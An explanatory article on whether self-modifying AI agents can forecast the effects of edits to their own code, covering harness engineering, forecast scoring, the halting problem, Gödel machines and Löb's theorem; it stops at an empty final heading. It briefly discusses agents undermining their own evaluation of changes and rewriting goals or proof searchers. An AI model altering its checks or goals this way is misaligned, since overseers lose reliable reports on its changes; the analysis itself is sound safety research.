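# Whether an AI system can reliably predict the effect of changes to its own code before running them

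## What it means to predict a change to one's own code

Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to its own program, to the code that trains it, or to its weights, the learned numbers that determine most of a language model's behaviour. Predicting a self-modification means stating what it will do before it runs. Several research groups have built systems that modify themselves, usually around a language model that reads its own code, proposes an edit and then tests the edited version on a set of tasks. The question is how reliable a forecast such a system can make after writing an edit and before testing it.

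Programmers mostly run a changed program to see what it does, rather than forecast the result. For a small fix, that takes a second and settles the matter, but self-modifying agents need much more time and computation for each test. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), ten rounds of edits, with 89 test tasks in each round, took about 32 hours. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) reports that rewriting and testing a coding agent 40 times, without any forecasting, used an average of about 49 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The problem is worse for code that trains a model, because the effect of an edit appears only after a training run. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Execution Bottleneck". When a run takes hours, a forecast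 that takes seconds can be useful even if it is fairly inaccurate.

Running the change may also do harm. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a coding agent's bad edit can corrupt a repository (the folder that holds a project's code) beyond repair before the agent receives any sign of trouble. An agent that edits itself may also break the tool it would have used to undo the edit.

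The standard protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a program can run without affecting other systems. It typically has its own copy of the files, little or no network access, and a cap on time and memory. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) lists running an agent's commands inside sandboxes among the routine jobs of the software around a model. A sandbox limits the damage but does not reduce the time or computation a run needs, so a ten-hour training run still takes ten hours. It also protects only what is outside it. The agents that Ge and colleagues describe already work inside containers, a common form of sandbox, but the repository they can ruin is inside the container too. To guard against that, an agent needs a disposable second copy of the repository.

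### The layers of an AI system's code

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is the ordinary program around the language model. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes the harness as controlling what the model sees at each step, which tools the model can call, what to keep when a conversation grows long, and when a task counts as finished. Lin and colleagues split the harness into seven kinds of file: the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), tool descriptions, the tools themselves, middleware that runs between the model's steps, skills, settings for helper agents, and long-term memory. Some of these files hold program text and others hold plain English, so "code" here includes both. Rewording an instruction counts as changing the agent's code, although nothing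 like a compiler checks the new wording.

*Self-Harness* (2026), Lin and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues all describe agents that rewrite the harness around the model but leave the model's weights unchanged.

Training code is the program that produces a model's weights. It repeatedly feeds examples to the model, measures the error and adjusts the weights. An edit to this code affects the model only when somebody runs the training, and the model may then behave differently in ways that the code doesn't specify. Whether such an edit is self-modification depends on which parts count as the system, so anyone who claims that a system modifies itself has to specify them. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, argues that a model has not modified itself if an outside trainer alters it, but that a larger system containing both the model and the trainer may have done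 so.

GPU kernels are small programs that each run one numerical operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a graphics processor. Training and using a model both consist largely of these operations, so a faster kernel speeds up all the code that uses it. Below the kernels is the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions and often reorders or removes operations in the process, and below that is the hardware. An agent seldom edits the compiler or the hardware, but the effect of its edits depends on both.

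### Four effects of one small change

Suppose an agent keeps reading the same files and decides to save time. It adds a cache, a store of text that it has already read, to its file-reading function:

```python
saved = {}

def read_file(path):
    if path not in saved:
        saved[path] = open(path).read()
    return saved[path]
```

The first call for a given file reads the disk and saves the text, and every later call returns the saved text. This makes reads faster, but if the agent reads a file, edits it on disk and reads it again, it gets the old version.

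Python's standard *linecache* module caches files in much this way and provides a separate call for programs whose files may have changed on disk. emilyemorehouse (2017) confirmed on Python's issue tracker that later reads do not check for changes and that this is expected. Whether the stale text is a fault depends on what the calling program needs.

The function's output is the easiest effect to predict, because a reader can work it out from just the function's code, the contents of the disk and the order of the calls. If a file hasn't changed since the first read, the function returns the same text as it would have before the edit. If the file has changed, the function returns the text from the first read.

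Speed and memory use are harder to predict. A repeated read skips the disk, but operating systems usually keep recently read files in memory anyway, so the gain could be large or too small to notice, and those five lines aren't enough to determine which. Memory use grows with every new file for as long as the agent runs. *agent-code 0.2.1*, a coding agent for the terminal, caps its file cache at 50 megabytes. It also drops a file from the cache when the file's modification time changes, which prevents most stale reads but requires checking that time.

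Success on tasks depends on how often the tasks require rereading an edited file and on what the language model does with stale text, both of which lie outside the function. The model might open the file another way and continue, conclude that its edit had failed and apply it a second time, or write the old text back with one new line added, erasing its own earlier work. *Cloud agents* (hfjallemark, 2026), a bug report to the makers of the coding tool Cursor, describes a real case with the same symptom but a different cause. For the first seconds of a session, the tool's file reader returned text from an older snapshot. Four agents set out to review the same change to a program, and two followed an outdated version of their own instruction file. No error appeared, and every later check showed the correct text.

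Forecasts of task success are usually about fixes and regressions. A fix is a task that failed before a change and passes after it, and a regression is the reverse. One edit can cause both. In an example from Ge and colleagues, a repository has 242 tests, one of which fails. An agent changes the output of a date-reading function, which makes the failing test pass but breaks other code that relied on the old output.

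The fourth effect is on how the system will judge later changes. Say the agent keeps its test scores in a file and reads that file through the new function. The function saves the first score it reads and returns that score every time afterwards, so the agent can't tell whether a later change helped or hurt. Koch makes the general point that a change to the machinery of revision can impair a system's ability to detect or correct later changes. Builders guard against direct tampering with the evaluation. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) instructs its agent not to modify tests or evaluation infrastructure, and Lin and colleagues make the program that checks the answers read-only. The cache would break neither rule, because it only changes how the agent reads the result. A forecaster who asks only whether the edit alters the evaluation would therefore miss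 the problem.

A sandbox could also miss the problem. If every trial starts a fresh agent on fresh files and reads each file only once, the cache passes every trial.

### Exact forecasts, good averages and guarantees

An exact forecast gives the result of a particular run, for example that reading some text, editing it and reading it again will return the old version. A forecaster that is good on average will be wrong about some changes but right often enough to be useful. A guarantee covers a single property over every possible run, such as the cache never holding more than 50 megabytes.

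These are easy to confuse, and the difference affects how a forecast can be used. Zheng and colleagues collected 18,438 pairs of solutions to machine-learning problems and asked language models to pick the better of each pair without running either. Given a checked report on the data, the models were right 61.5% of the time, where chance is about 50%. An agent built on these forecasts still converged six times as fast, because it used them to choose which solutions to run and then ran them, so a wrong forecast only wasted some time. If the agent had adopted the favoured solution without running it, 61.5% accuracy would have been too low to rely on for anything important.

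Guarantees, by contrast, are strong but narrow. A guaranteed cap on memory, for example, doesn't rule out stale text. That would take a separate guarantee that the function never returns text older than the latest write. Even the date check in *agent-code 0.2.1* doesn't quite secure this, because a file system that records times coarsely can give two quick writes the same date. A proof would have to rule that case out. Koch lists static analysis, the examination of a program's text without running it, as a way to establish *some* properties in advance. It can't establish all of them, because no method can answer every such question about every program. Exact forecasts of individual runs don't add up to a guarantee either. Correctly predicting a thousand runs of the cache in which nobody edits a file doesn't show what happens when somebody edits one.

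### Scoring a forecast

Most forecasts of self-modifications are meant to be accurate on average, so their accuracy has to be measured. Suppose the agent will use the new cache on 100 tasks that it could solve before the change, and it first lists the ones it expects the cache to break.

Precision is the share of the listed tasks that do break.

> The agent lists 5 tasks, and 2 of them break.
> Precision = 2/5 = 40%.

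Recall is the share of the broken tasks that were on the list.

> The cache breaks 10 tasks, and the list had 2 of them.
> Recall = 2/10 = 20%.

Recall or precision alone is easy to inflate. An agent that lists all 100 tasks gets a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. Listing tasks at random would also give a precision of 10% on average, so a precision of 40% is four times better than chance. For a safety gate, a rule or test that accepts or rejects each proposed self-modification, recall on regressions matters most, because a regression that nobody predicted gives the gate no grounds for rejecting the edit.

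Calibration applies to forecasts that carry a probability. It is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of forecasts that prove right.

A forecaster is well calibrated if 80 of 100 forecasts made with 80% confidence come true. If only 60 come true, the forecaster is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Some systems rely directly on calibrated confidence. *MLE-World* (2026) predicts what a machine-learning experiment would print, and uses its confidence to decide whether to run the experiment. If that confidence were badly calibrated, it would skip the wrong runs. Ge and colleagues train their model to mark each forecast as one to trust or one to abstain from, and they set the penalty for misplaced trust so that trusting forecasts raises the expected reward only above a chosen accuracy. If that accuracy is 80%, the penalty for a wrong trusted forecast is four times the reward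 for a right one.

A steady bias is easy to remove. Xie and colleagues subtract the forecaster's average past overestimate from each score it predicts. But a calibrated forecaster can still provide almost no information about a particular edit. If edits break 10 tasks in 100 on average, a forecaster that answers "10%" for every task under every edit is perfectly calibrated, yet it gives dangerous and safe edits the same forecast.

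Brier loss penalizes that failing as well as overconfidence. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower loss is better.

> Forecast: 80% that a task passes. It passes: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
> It fails: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 each time, which makes a handy mark to beat. With more than two possible outcomes, one adds up the squares:

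$$\text{Brier loss} = \sum_{c} (p_c - o_c)^2$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability given to outcome $c$, and $o_c$ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the rest. The sum ranges from 0 to 2. For coding tasks, Xie and colleagues distinguish four outcomes: the agent's patch passes the tests, the patch fails them, the run never finishes, or it finishes without a patch. Assigning 25% to each gives a loss of 0.75. For their mathematical-grading tasks, they use three outcomes and halve the sum, so an even spread gives a loss of 0.33. A loss of 0.6 is therefore better than an even spread on the coding tasks but much worse than one on the grading tasks.

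## A program that contradicts any forecast of itself

Even a forecaster with a low Brier loss makes mistakes, and no improvement to its design can remove them all. For any forecaster that can be written as a program, there is another program whose behaviour it gets wrong, and the proof shows how to write that program.

Suppose somebody has written a function called `forecast`. It takes the text of a program that prints a single digit, 0 or 1, and returns the digit it expects. It may work by careful analysis, by a huge language model or by guesswork, as long as it always returns the same answer for the same text. Anyone who has `forecast` can write this:

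```python
def contrary():
    if forecast(text_of_contrary) == 1:
        print(0)
    else:
        print(1)
```

`contrary` prints 0 if `forecast` returns 1, and 1 if `forecast` returns 0. If `forecast` never returns, `contrary` prints nothing, and there is no forecast. This is true however `forecast` works. A better model might return a different digit, but `contrary` would then print the other one.

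### From the contrary program to the halting problem

`contrary` needs a copy of its own text, which looks circular. The usual way to avoid the circularity is to write a program that accepts any program's text as input, then run it on its own text. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) presents the standard proof in this form. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. For a self-modifying agent, that includes determining whether an edit will make it hang.

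If some procedure always solved the halting problem correctly, a programmer could use it to write a program *q* that takes the text of a program *p* and checks whether *p* would halt if given its own text. The program *q* then loops forever if *p* would halt, and halts if *p* would run forever. When given its own text, *q* would halt if and only if it didn't halt. This is impossible, so no such procedure exists.

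Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because of a table. List every program down the side and every program's text along the top, and enter what each program does with each text. The first three rows might look like this:

| Program | Given A's text | Given B's text | Given C's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | halts | runs forever | halts |
| B | halts | halts | runs forever |
| C | runs forever | halts | runs forever |

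The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, reads "halts, halts, runs forever". *q* does the opposite in each column, so it differs from A on A's text, from B on B's text, and so on down the list. *q* therefore isn't on the list, even though the list holds every program. Every part of *q* except the halting procedure is easy to write, so that procedure can't exist.

Most accounts credit this result to Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. Hamkins and Nenu point out that his paper never mentions halting, and that he designed his machines to run forever. He used a diagonal argument to prove that no procedure can always tell whether a machine will keep producing digits forever, and from this that none can always tell whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the halting proof in 1952, and Martin Davis gave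 the problem its name. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because the printing problem is almost the same as the halting problem. The printing problem is also closer to the question a safety check has to answer, since "will this program ever print a 0?" has the same form as "will this program ever delete this file?"

### Rice's theorem

The same limit applies to far more than halting. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, summed up his result as "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". If a yes-or-no question about what programs compute has different answers for different programs, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. The limit does not cover questions about a program's text, so a procedure can check whether a program contains a `while` loop.

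One question of this kind matters a great deal for self-modification: does an edit leave a function's results unchanged? Here is an edit that adds one line:

```python
def old(x):
    return x * x

def new(x):
    mystery()
    return x * x
```

`mystery` can be any program, and `new` ignores whatever it returns. If `mystery` halts, `new` returns the same result as `old` for every `x`. If `mystery` runs forever, `new` never returns a result. A checker that could always determine whether an edit preserves a function's results would therefore solve the halting problem, so nobody can build one.

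Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) apply the argument to safety checks in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They call a program harmful if it ever enters one of a fixed list of forbidden states. A program can run the safety checker on itself and then do harm if the checker clears it, but not if the checker labels it harmful. Either verdict is wrong because the program does the opposite of what the checker predicted.

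### The version with a time limit

In practice, the harness stops an agent after a set time, such as an hour, or after a fixed number of steps. Running the program until it is stopped always shows what it does within the limit, but forecasting is meant to avoid that run. The question is therefore whether a forecaster can always answer sooner than the run would.

It can't. Suppose `forecast` always answers within *T* steps, where a step is one basic operation of the machine. `contrary` waits at most *T* steps for the answer and then needs a few more to compare it and print the other digit. Counting the steps needed to prepare the call as well, let *c* be the total of these extra steps. Then:

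$$\text{running time of contrary} \le T + c$$

The forecast for this program is still wrong. If *T* is a billion and *c* is 100, a forecaster allowed a billion steps fails on a program that finishes within a billion and one hundred steps. Running the program would give the right answer at most 100 steps after the forecaster gave the wrong one.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for halting before a deadline. Their program calls a forecaster to predict whether the program itself will halt within *T* steps. If the forecaster returns "does not halt in time", the program stops immediately, and otherwise it loops forever. Suppose the forecaster never returns a false answer but may return "don't know". It can't return "halts in time", because the program would then loop. It also can't return "does not halt in time" before about step *T* − *c*, because the program would then stop before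 the deadline. So it can only return "don't know" until nearly *T* steps have passed.

A person who trusts this forecaster to make no false claims can do better than it by proving, in a few lines, that the program doesn't halt in time. The program halts only if the forecaster returns "does not halt in time". If the program did halt in time, that claim would be false, so the program doesn't halt in time. The proof is equally short whether *T* is a thousand or a trillion.

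All these constructions require the program to have access to the forecaster. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) states this condition explicitly for laboratory experiments in which a predictor must state, before a deadline, which bit an experiment will record. No deterministic predictor can be right about every experiment in a class where the experiment can query the predictor during the same run. A laboratory could keep the predictor separate from the experiment, but this is harder for an AI system that forecasts its own changes, because the forecaster is part of the system and the rest of the code can call it.

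### Why a system can't outrun itself

A system might try to predict its own decision by running a fast simulation of itself. Suppose an agent takes an hour to decide whether to adopt an edit, and a simulation of the whole agent gives the decision in 30 minutes. The agent could run the simulation during its hour, read the result and decide the opposite, making the simulation wrong. There is also an infinite regress, because the agent's hour includes running the simulation, so the simulation has to include a simulation of itself, and so on.

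Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, gives the argument in general form, adapting a theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. He numbers all the decision-making programs that must answer yes or no within time *T*, counting silence as no. Let *f*(*d*, *k*) be the decision of program *d* on problem *k*. If some method could compute *f* within time *T*, then so could a program *g* that computes the opposite of the diagonal:

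$$g(k) = \text{NOT } f(k, k)$$

*g* would then be one of the numbered programs. When *g* receives its own number as the problem, its decision must be both *f*(*g*, *g*), by the definition of *f*, and NOT *f*(*g*, *g*), by the definition of *g*, which is impossible. So any general method for working out what such programs decide must sometimes take longer than the programs do. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* similarly concludes that every universal predictor is "too slow" for certain tasks, including predicting some of its own actions.

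Lloyd writes in his summary that a time-limited decider takes longer to simulate its decision process than to carry it out, but his proof covers only some decisions. The broader claim is usually true for plain step-by-step simulation on the same machine. The simulator has to look up each instruction in a stored copy of the program, carry it out on a stored copy of the memory and keep track of its place, so each simulated step takes several real ones.

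An outside forecaster has an advantage over a program forecasting itself. Lloyd allows that a neuroscientist monitoring a person's brain might predict her decision before she knows it herself. Similarly, a faster computer can simulate a slower agent ahead of time, as long as the agent doesn't see the result before it decides.

### What the argument rules out

The theorem is that every forecaster fails on some program, but no single program defeats every forecaster. A second forecaster can predict `contrary` perfectly by running `forecast` on it and reversing the answer. A designer could add that rule to `forecast`, but as Panigrahy and Sharan note, somebody can then write a new contrary program against the improved version. Any single program either halts or doesn't, so one of the two fixed answers is right for it, even if nobody knows which.

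So the theorem doesn't rule out forecasting the effect of a given edit. The file cache from earlier, for instance, never calls a forecaster, so it can't look up a forecast of its behavior and do the opposite.

A program can be hard to predict even if it doesn't contradict forecasts of itself. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that searches for twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, and produces another digit each time it finds a new pair. It will produce digits forever only if there are infinitely many twin primes, and mathematicians don't know whether there are. The program never refers to itself and would take a few lines to write.

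The theorem also gives no error rate for the edits that an agent actually proposes. A forecaster could get 99.9% of them right, or do no better than chance, without contradicting it. Lloyd cites work showing that any method must sometimes fail on halting questions, but that better methods can keep lowering the failure rate. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and accept that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that programs that query an AI system about themselves may become plausible as such systems become more general.

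A mild form of this could easily arise in a self-modifying agent. Suppose an agent forecasts that an edit will break task 12 and writes the forecast in its memory file. When the edited agent reaches task 12, it reads the forecast, takes extra care because of it and passes, so the forecast turns out to be wrong. No theorem makes this inevitable, and a designer can prevent it by storing forecasts where the edited agent can't read them.

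### Three ways round it

A designer can guarantee that every program halts by restricting the language so that the number of times each loop runs is set before it starts and no function can call itself. This rules out some useful programs, such as an agent that waits for instructions until somebody switches it off, which needs a loop with no fixed count. Even in such a language, no procedure can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they always return the same results.

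Another restriction is to limit the program's memory. With a fixed amount, a deterministic program must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so a checker can in principle go through every state. This works for small controllers, but a million bits of memory, about 125 kilobytes, allow 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> states, far too many to check.

Another way is to let the analyser answer "unknown". *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) has language models do this for C programs. A model must answer that the program stops on every input, that it runs forever on some input, or that the result is unknown. If it answers "runs forever", it must also supply a witness, which is a graph of program states with a cycle in it. A separate checker can confirm the witness in under a second, so nobody has to trust the model about the endless loop.

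A safety gate can reject any edit that the analyser labels "unknown". If the analyser gives no false labels, the gate will never accept a bad edit, but it will reject some harmless ones. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that this is unavoidable. Their example is a program that runs the analyser on itself, loops forever if the analyser labels it well-behaved (meaning that it always stops), and otherwise returns 0. An analyser that gives no false labels can't label this program well-behaved, so the program returns 0 and is therefore well-behaved. Anyone who assumes that the analyser is accurate can prove this, but the analyser can never confirm it. Löb's theorem places a related limit on what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.

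The limit also applies to forecasters that state a probability of halting. Panigrahy and Sharan count such a forecaster as calibrated if its stated probability is never off by more than 25 percentage points. For every calibrated forecaster that always finishes, there is a program that halts with a probability of at least 99% but on which the forecaster must always abstain.

The remaining way is to prove one property of one program. Termination provers, which search for a proof that a program always stops, have done this for certain routines in Windows device drivers. Some proofs are short enough to do by hand. For example, the cached `read_file` function never successfully reads the same path from disk twice, provided that no other code changes `saved` and no two calls overlap. This is because it reads the disk only when the path is missing from `saved`, a successful read adds the path, and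 nothing removes it. The proof holds for every run, whatever the language model that calls the function does.

### Replacing a factoring module

These claims are easily mixed up, as in a comment thread on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI. One commenter argued that no AI can predict its own decisions in detail before making them, even if it knows its source code, because it would have to run the code to learn the result.

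Another commenter replied with the counterexample of an AI whose main decision function first checks whether the AI is under water. If so, it self-destructs, and otherwise it hands the decision to a very complex function. The AI can predict what it would do under water by reading those lines, without running anything. In a further example, a program counts through two enormous nested loops and then always defects, so anyone who reads the code knows the decision long before the loops would finish.

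The first commenter answered that code this transparent doesn't make intelligent decisions, and later explained that by "decision" he meant an experience with no mathematical definition. That meaning protects his claim from counterexamples, but the diagonal argument doesn't apply to the claim either, because it covers only what programs output.

Another reply left aside the prediction of decisions. Suppose an AI has a module that factors whole numbers by trying one divisor after another. The AI can examine the module and replace it with a faster one, even though it can't predict the module's precise behaviour without running it. The replacement could use the number field sieve, for example, which is an efficient method for very large numbers.

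The commenter didn't spell out why such a swap could be safe, but factoring makes it easy to see. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, while checking them only takes multiplying them together and testing that each is prime. So the AI can put a check around the new module:

```python
def factor(n):
    factors = fast_factor(n)
    if product(factors) == n and all(is_prime(f) for f in factors):
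        return factors
    return slow_factor(n)
```

If the old module and the check are correct, every answer that `factor` returns is correct, even if `fast_factor` is full of mistakes. `fast_factor` might still run forever. Predicting whether it will is the halting problem again, but a time limit makes that prediction unnecessary. `fast_factor` might also alter files it shouldn't, so it should run in a sandbox.

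The two sides were therefore defending different claims. The diagonal argument and its time-limited version support a weaker form of the first commenter's claim: no AI has a general method for predicting all of its decisions. The underwater example shows that it can still know some of them in advance. The factoring reply supports a claim that matters more for self-modification, that an AI can have good grounds for a change without forecasting what it will decide afterwards.

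Those grounds depend on a quick check, which many edits lack. An agent can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, but it has no similar way to check a reworded instruction. Even for factoring, multiplication verifies only the answers and doesn't predict speed. The number field sieve is slower than simpler methods on small numbers, so an agent that mostly factors small numbers would lose time by switching to it.

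## The Gödel machine and Milawa: rewriting only after a proof

An agent that has no quick way to check a new module's answers can try to prove, before installing the module, that it will work. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system built on this idea. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after it has found a formal proof that the rewrite will be useful. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how statements of arithmetic can refer to their own provability.

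Each line of a formal proof either is an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a short program can check the proof line by line. If the axioms are true, the conclusion must be true as well, so a proof that a rewrite will help is a prediction that can't be wrong.

Schmidhuber also had a practical reason to prefer proofs to tests. His machine has one lifetime in which it tries to collect as much reward as possible. A fair test of a strategy for the rest of that lifetime would take all the time left, while a proof of how the test would turn out might take only a moment.

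### How a Gödel machine decides on a rewrite

The Gödel machine starts with a program that has two parts. An ordinary problem solver deals with the outside world and earns reward. A proof searcher keeps producing candidate rewriting programs, each called `switchprog` and paired with a proof about it. When a proof reaches the required theorem, the machine runs the paired `switchprog`, which may replace the whole program, including the proof searcher.

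The required theorem compares two futures. A single bit of memory, `switchbit`, determines whether control passes to `switchprog` at a time *t*₁. Let *u* be the machine's utility, usually the total reward it can expect from then until the end of its life. The machine must prove that

$$u(\text{switchbit} = 1 \text{ at } t_1) > u(\text{switchbit} = 0 \text{ at } t_1)$$

The time *t*₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the theorem takes time. A small routine first checks whether *t*₁ has passed and, if so, drops the rewrite. The utility also accounts for the resources that computation uses, so a rewrite that improves the machine's decisions but makes them too slow would fail the test.

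To prove anything of this kind, the machine needs axioms about itself and its surroundings. The initial program contains six kinds:

| Axioms about | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each step changes the memory | The instruction pointer, which marks the next instruction, rises by one unless there is a jump or an overflow |
| Rewards | What inputs and actions are worth | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits read "11" |
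| Environment | How inputs can depend on the machine's outputs | The next input depends only on the current state |
| Uncertainty | Probability, arithmetic and the handling of text | The usual laws of probability |
| Initial state | What the memory holds at the start, including the program | Bits 7 to 9 start as "010" |
| Utility | The goal | Maximize expected reward |

The program therefore contains a complete description of itself, which is possible for the same reason that a program can print its own text.

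The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. These programs can change the current proof only through six fixed instructions, such as "add axiom number *n*" or "apply rule *k* to lines *m* and *n*". None of the six can add an invalid line. One of them reads part of the memory and adds a theorem to the proof stating what that part held at a given time. Schmidhuber included it partly because the fastest way to learn a program's output is sometimes to run the program. A Gödel machine can therefore run some code, read the result and use it in a proof.

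The machine only has to work out which utility is higher, not the exact value of either. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 pm and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to plan the best route, but it can prove that leaving now beats its old policy of staying in, and settle the details on the way.

### The sense in which the rewrites are optimal

The right-hand side of the inequality covers the case where `switchbit` stays at 0 and the machine keeps searching, so it already includes better improvements the machine may find later. This is Schmidhuber's answer to the concern that a machine that takes the first provable improvement is likely to miss better ones.

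Suppose rewrite A would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110, but the machine would find rewrite B, which would raise it to 150, if it searched for one more minute. Continuing to search then has an expected reward of almost 150, so the theorem that switching to A now is better is false. A machine with true axioms can't prove it, so it keeps searching.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem establishes that whenever the machine switches to a rewrite, switching has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. He assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. That isn't quite enough, because consistent axioms can still be false, and a machine with a false description of its hardware could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

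The result is also relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial searcher. It applies to the decision to switch programs and does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a good one. If the axioms are too weak to prove that any rewrite is useful, the machine will keep its first program indefinitely, which is consistent with the theorem.

Because the utility covers the whole future, a proof that a rewrite is useful must also account for every later rewrite it leads to. The machine can change its goal, but only if the change is better as judged by the old goal. In a world where reward comes from repeating one action as fast as possible, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time.

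### Why nobody has built one in full

The first problem a builder would meet is the length of the search. Each proof-writing program gets a share of the search time that shrinks with its length:

$$P(w) = K^{-\ell(w)}$$

Here *K* is the number of possible instructions and *ℓ*(*w*) is the number of instructions in the program *w*. Schmidhuber proves that this search takes at most a constant multiple of the time the best proof-writing program would need, but the constant is 1/*P*(*w*). With 10 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of the search time. If it needed a millionth of a second to write its proof, the search could take about three million years to give it that much time.

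Schmidhuber criticizes earlier search methods by Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter for slowdowns of this kind, typically by factors far above 10<sup>1000</sup>. His machine has an advantage in principle because it can rewrite its own searcher, but it still has to find the first such rewrite with the original, slow searcher. He ends the paper with the open practical question of which theorems a builder should supply as extra axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

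The axioms would also have to describe the world in which the machine earns its reward. Schmidhuber points out that they can be vague, such as an assumption that some unknown computable process produces the inputs. But the vaguer they are, the less the machine can prove. A proof that rewording an instruction will help a coding agent solve more tasks would need axioms about which tasks people will send and how a language model with billions of weights will respond to the new wording, and nobody has written such axioms.

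Some useful rewrites can't be proved useful. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove. He is less worried by Rice's theorem, because it concerns programs with infinitely many possible inputs, and a real machine encounters only finitely many events in its lifetime. This makes more questions answerable in principle, though the proofs may still be long.

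The Darwin Gödel Machine, a much later system, keeps the name but tests its rewrites instead of proving them useful.

### Löb's theorem

A machine that relies on proofs has trouble verifying a later version of itself that also relies on proofs, even with unlimited time, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let *T* be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Since one can encode proofs as numbers, *T* can express statements about what *T* proves. Write Prov(*A*) for the statement "*T* proves *A*". One would expect *T* to be able to prove, for every statement *A*, that

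$$\text{Prov}(A) \rightarrow A$$

Soundness is the principle that if *T* proves a statement *A*, then *A* is true. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this implication only for statements *A* that it can already prove.

The proof is short if one accepts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency:

1. Suppose *T* proves Prov(*A*) → *A* but doesn't prove *A*.
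2. Add "not *A*" to *T* as a new axiom. The enlarged system is consistent, because *T* doesn't prove *A*.
3. The enlarged system proves "not *A*" and also Prov(*A*) → *A*, so it proves that *T* doesn't prove *A*.
4. But "*T* doesn't prove *A*" amounts to "adding 'not *A*' to *T* causes no contradiction". The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids.

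For example, let *A* be "0 = 1". A person who trusts *T* will agree that if *T* proved 0 = 1, then 0 would equal 1, since they are sure *T* never proves it. *T* can't prove this implication, because it would then also prove that 0 = 1.

### Approving a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied Löb's theorem to self-modification. They call an agent "tiling" if it will approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which will then approve others, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most straightforward way to define such an agent fails because of a problem they named the Löbian obstacle.

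Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in *T* that the action will achieve a goal *G*. It considers replacing itself with a successor that is faster but follows the same rule and uses the same system *T*. The replacement is itself an action, so the agent must prove that it will achieve *G*. It might reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action *a* only if *T* proves "*a* achieves *G*".
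2. So whatever action the successor takes, *T* proves that it achieves *G*.
3. So whatever action the successor takes, it achieves *G*.

The agent can establish step 2 by reading the successor's code. To get from step 2 to step 3, it must prove "if *T* proves that *a* achieves *G*, then *a* achieves *G*" for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only for actions it can already prove will achieve *G*.

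Suppose one possible action is deleting a backup, which would be a disaster. The agent can't prove "if *T* proves that deleting the backup achieves *G*, then deleting it does achieve *G*", because it would then also prove that deleting the backup achieves *G*. Nor can it prove that *T* contains no proof that the deletion achieves *G*. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so showing that even one statement is unprovable in *T* would show that *T* is consistent, which the agent can't do.

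The agent can still approve a successor if it has first examined every action the successor could take. But then it must do the successor's thinking in advance, and the usual reason for building a better successor is that it will find good actions the present agent can't foresee.

Another option is for the successor to reason in a weaker system. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with an added axiom scheme stating that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same for *T*₁, and so on up to *T*₅. An agent that reasons in *T*₅ can approve a successor that reasons in *T*₄, which can approve one that reasons in *T*₃. After five replacements, the agent reasons in *T*₀, and the series has no weaker system for its successor. Each generation can also prove less than the one before.

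A Gödel machine faces the same gap. To show that a faster proof searcher is worth having, it needs a reason to think that the rewrites the searcher finds will be good. The natural reason is that the searcher acts only on proofs and that whatever the axioms prove is true, but the axioms can't prove their own soundness. Schmidhuber suggests that doubling the speed of part of the searcher may be easy to justify. That seems right if the saved time goes to the problem solver, but if it goes into finding more rewrites, Löb's theorem prevents the machine from justifying the change by proving its axioms sound.

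### Weaver's repair

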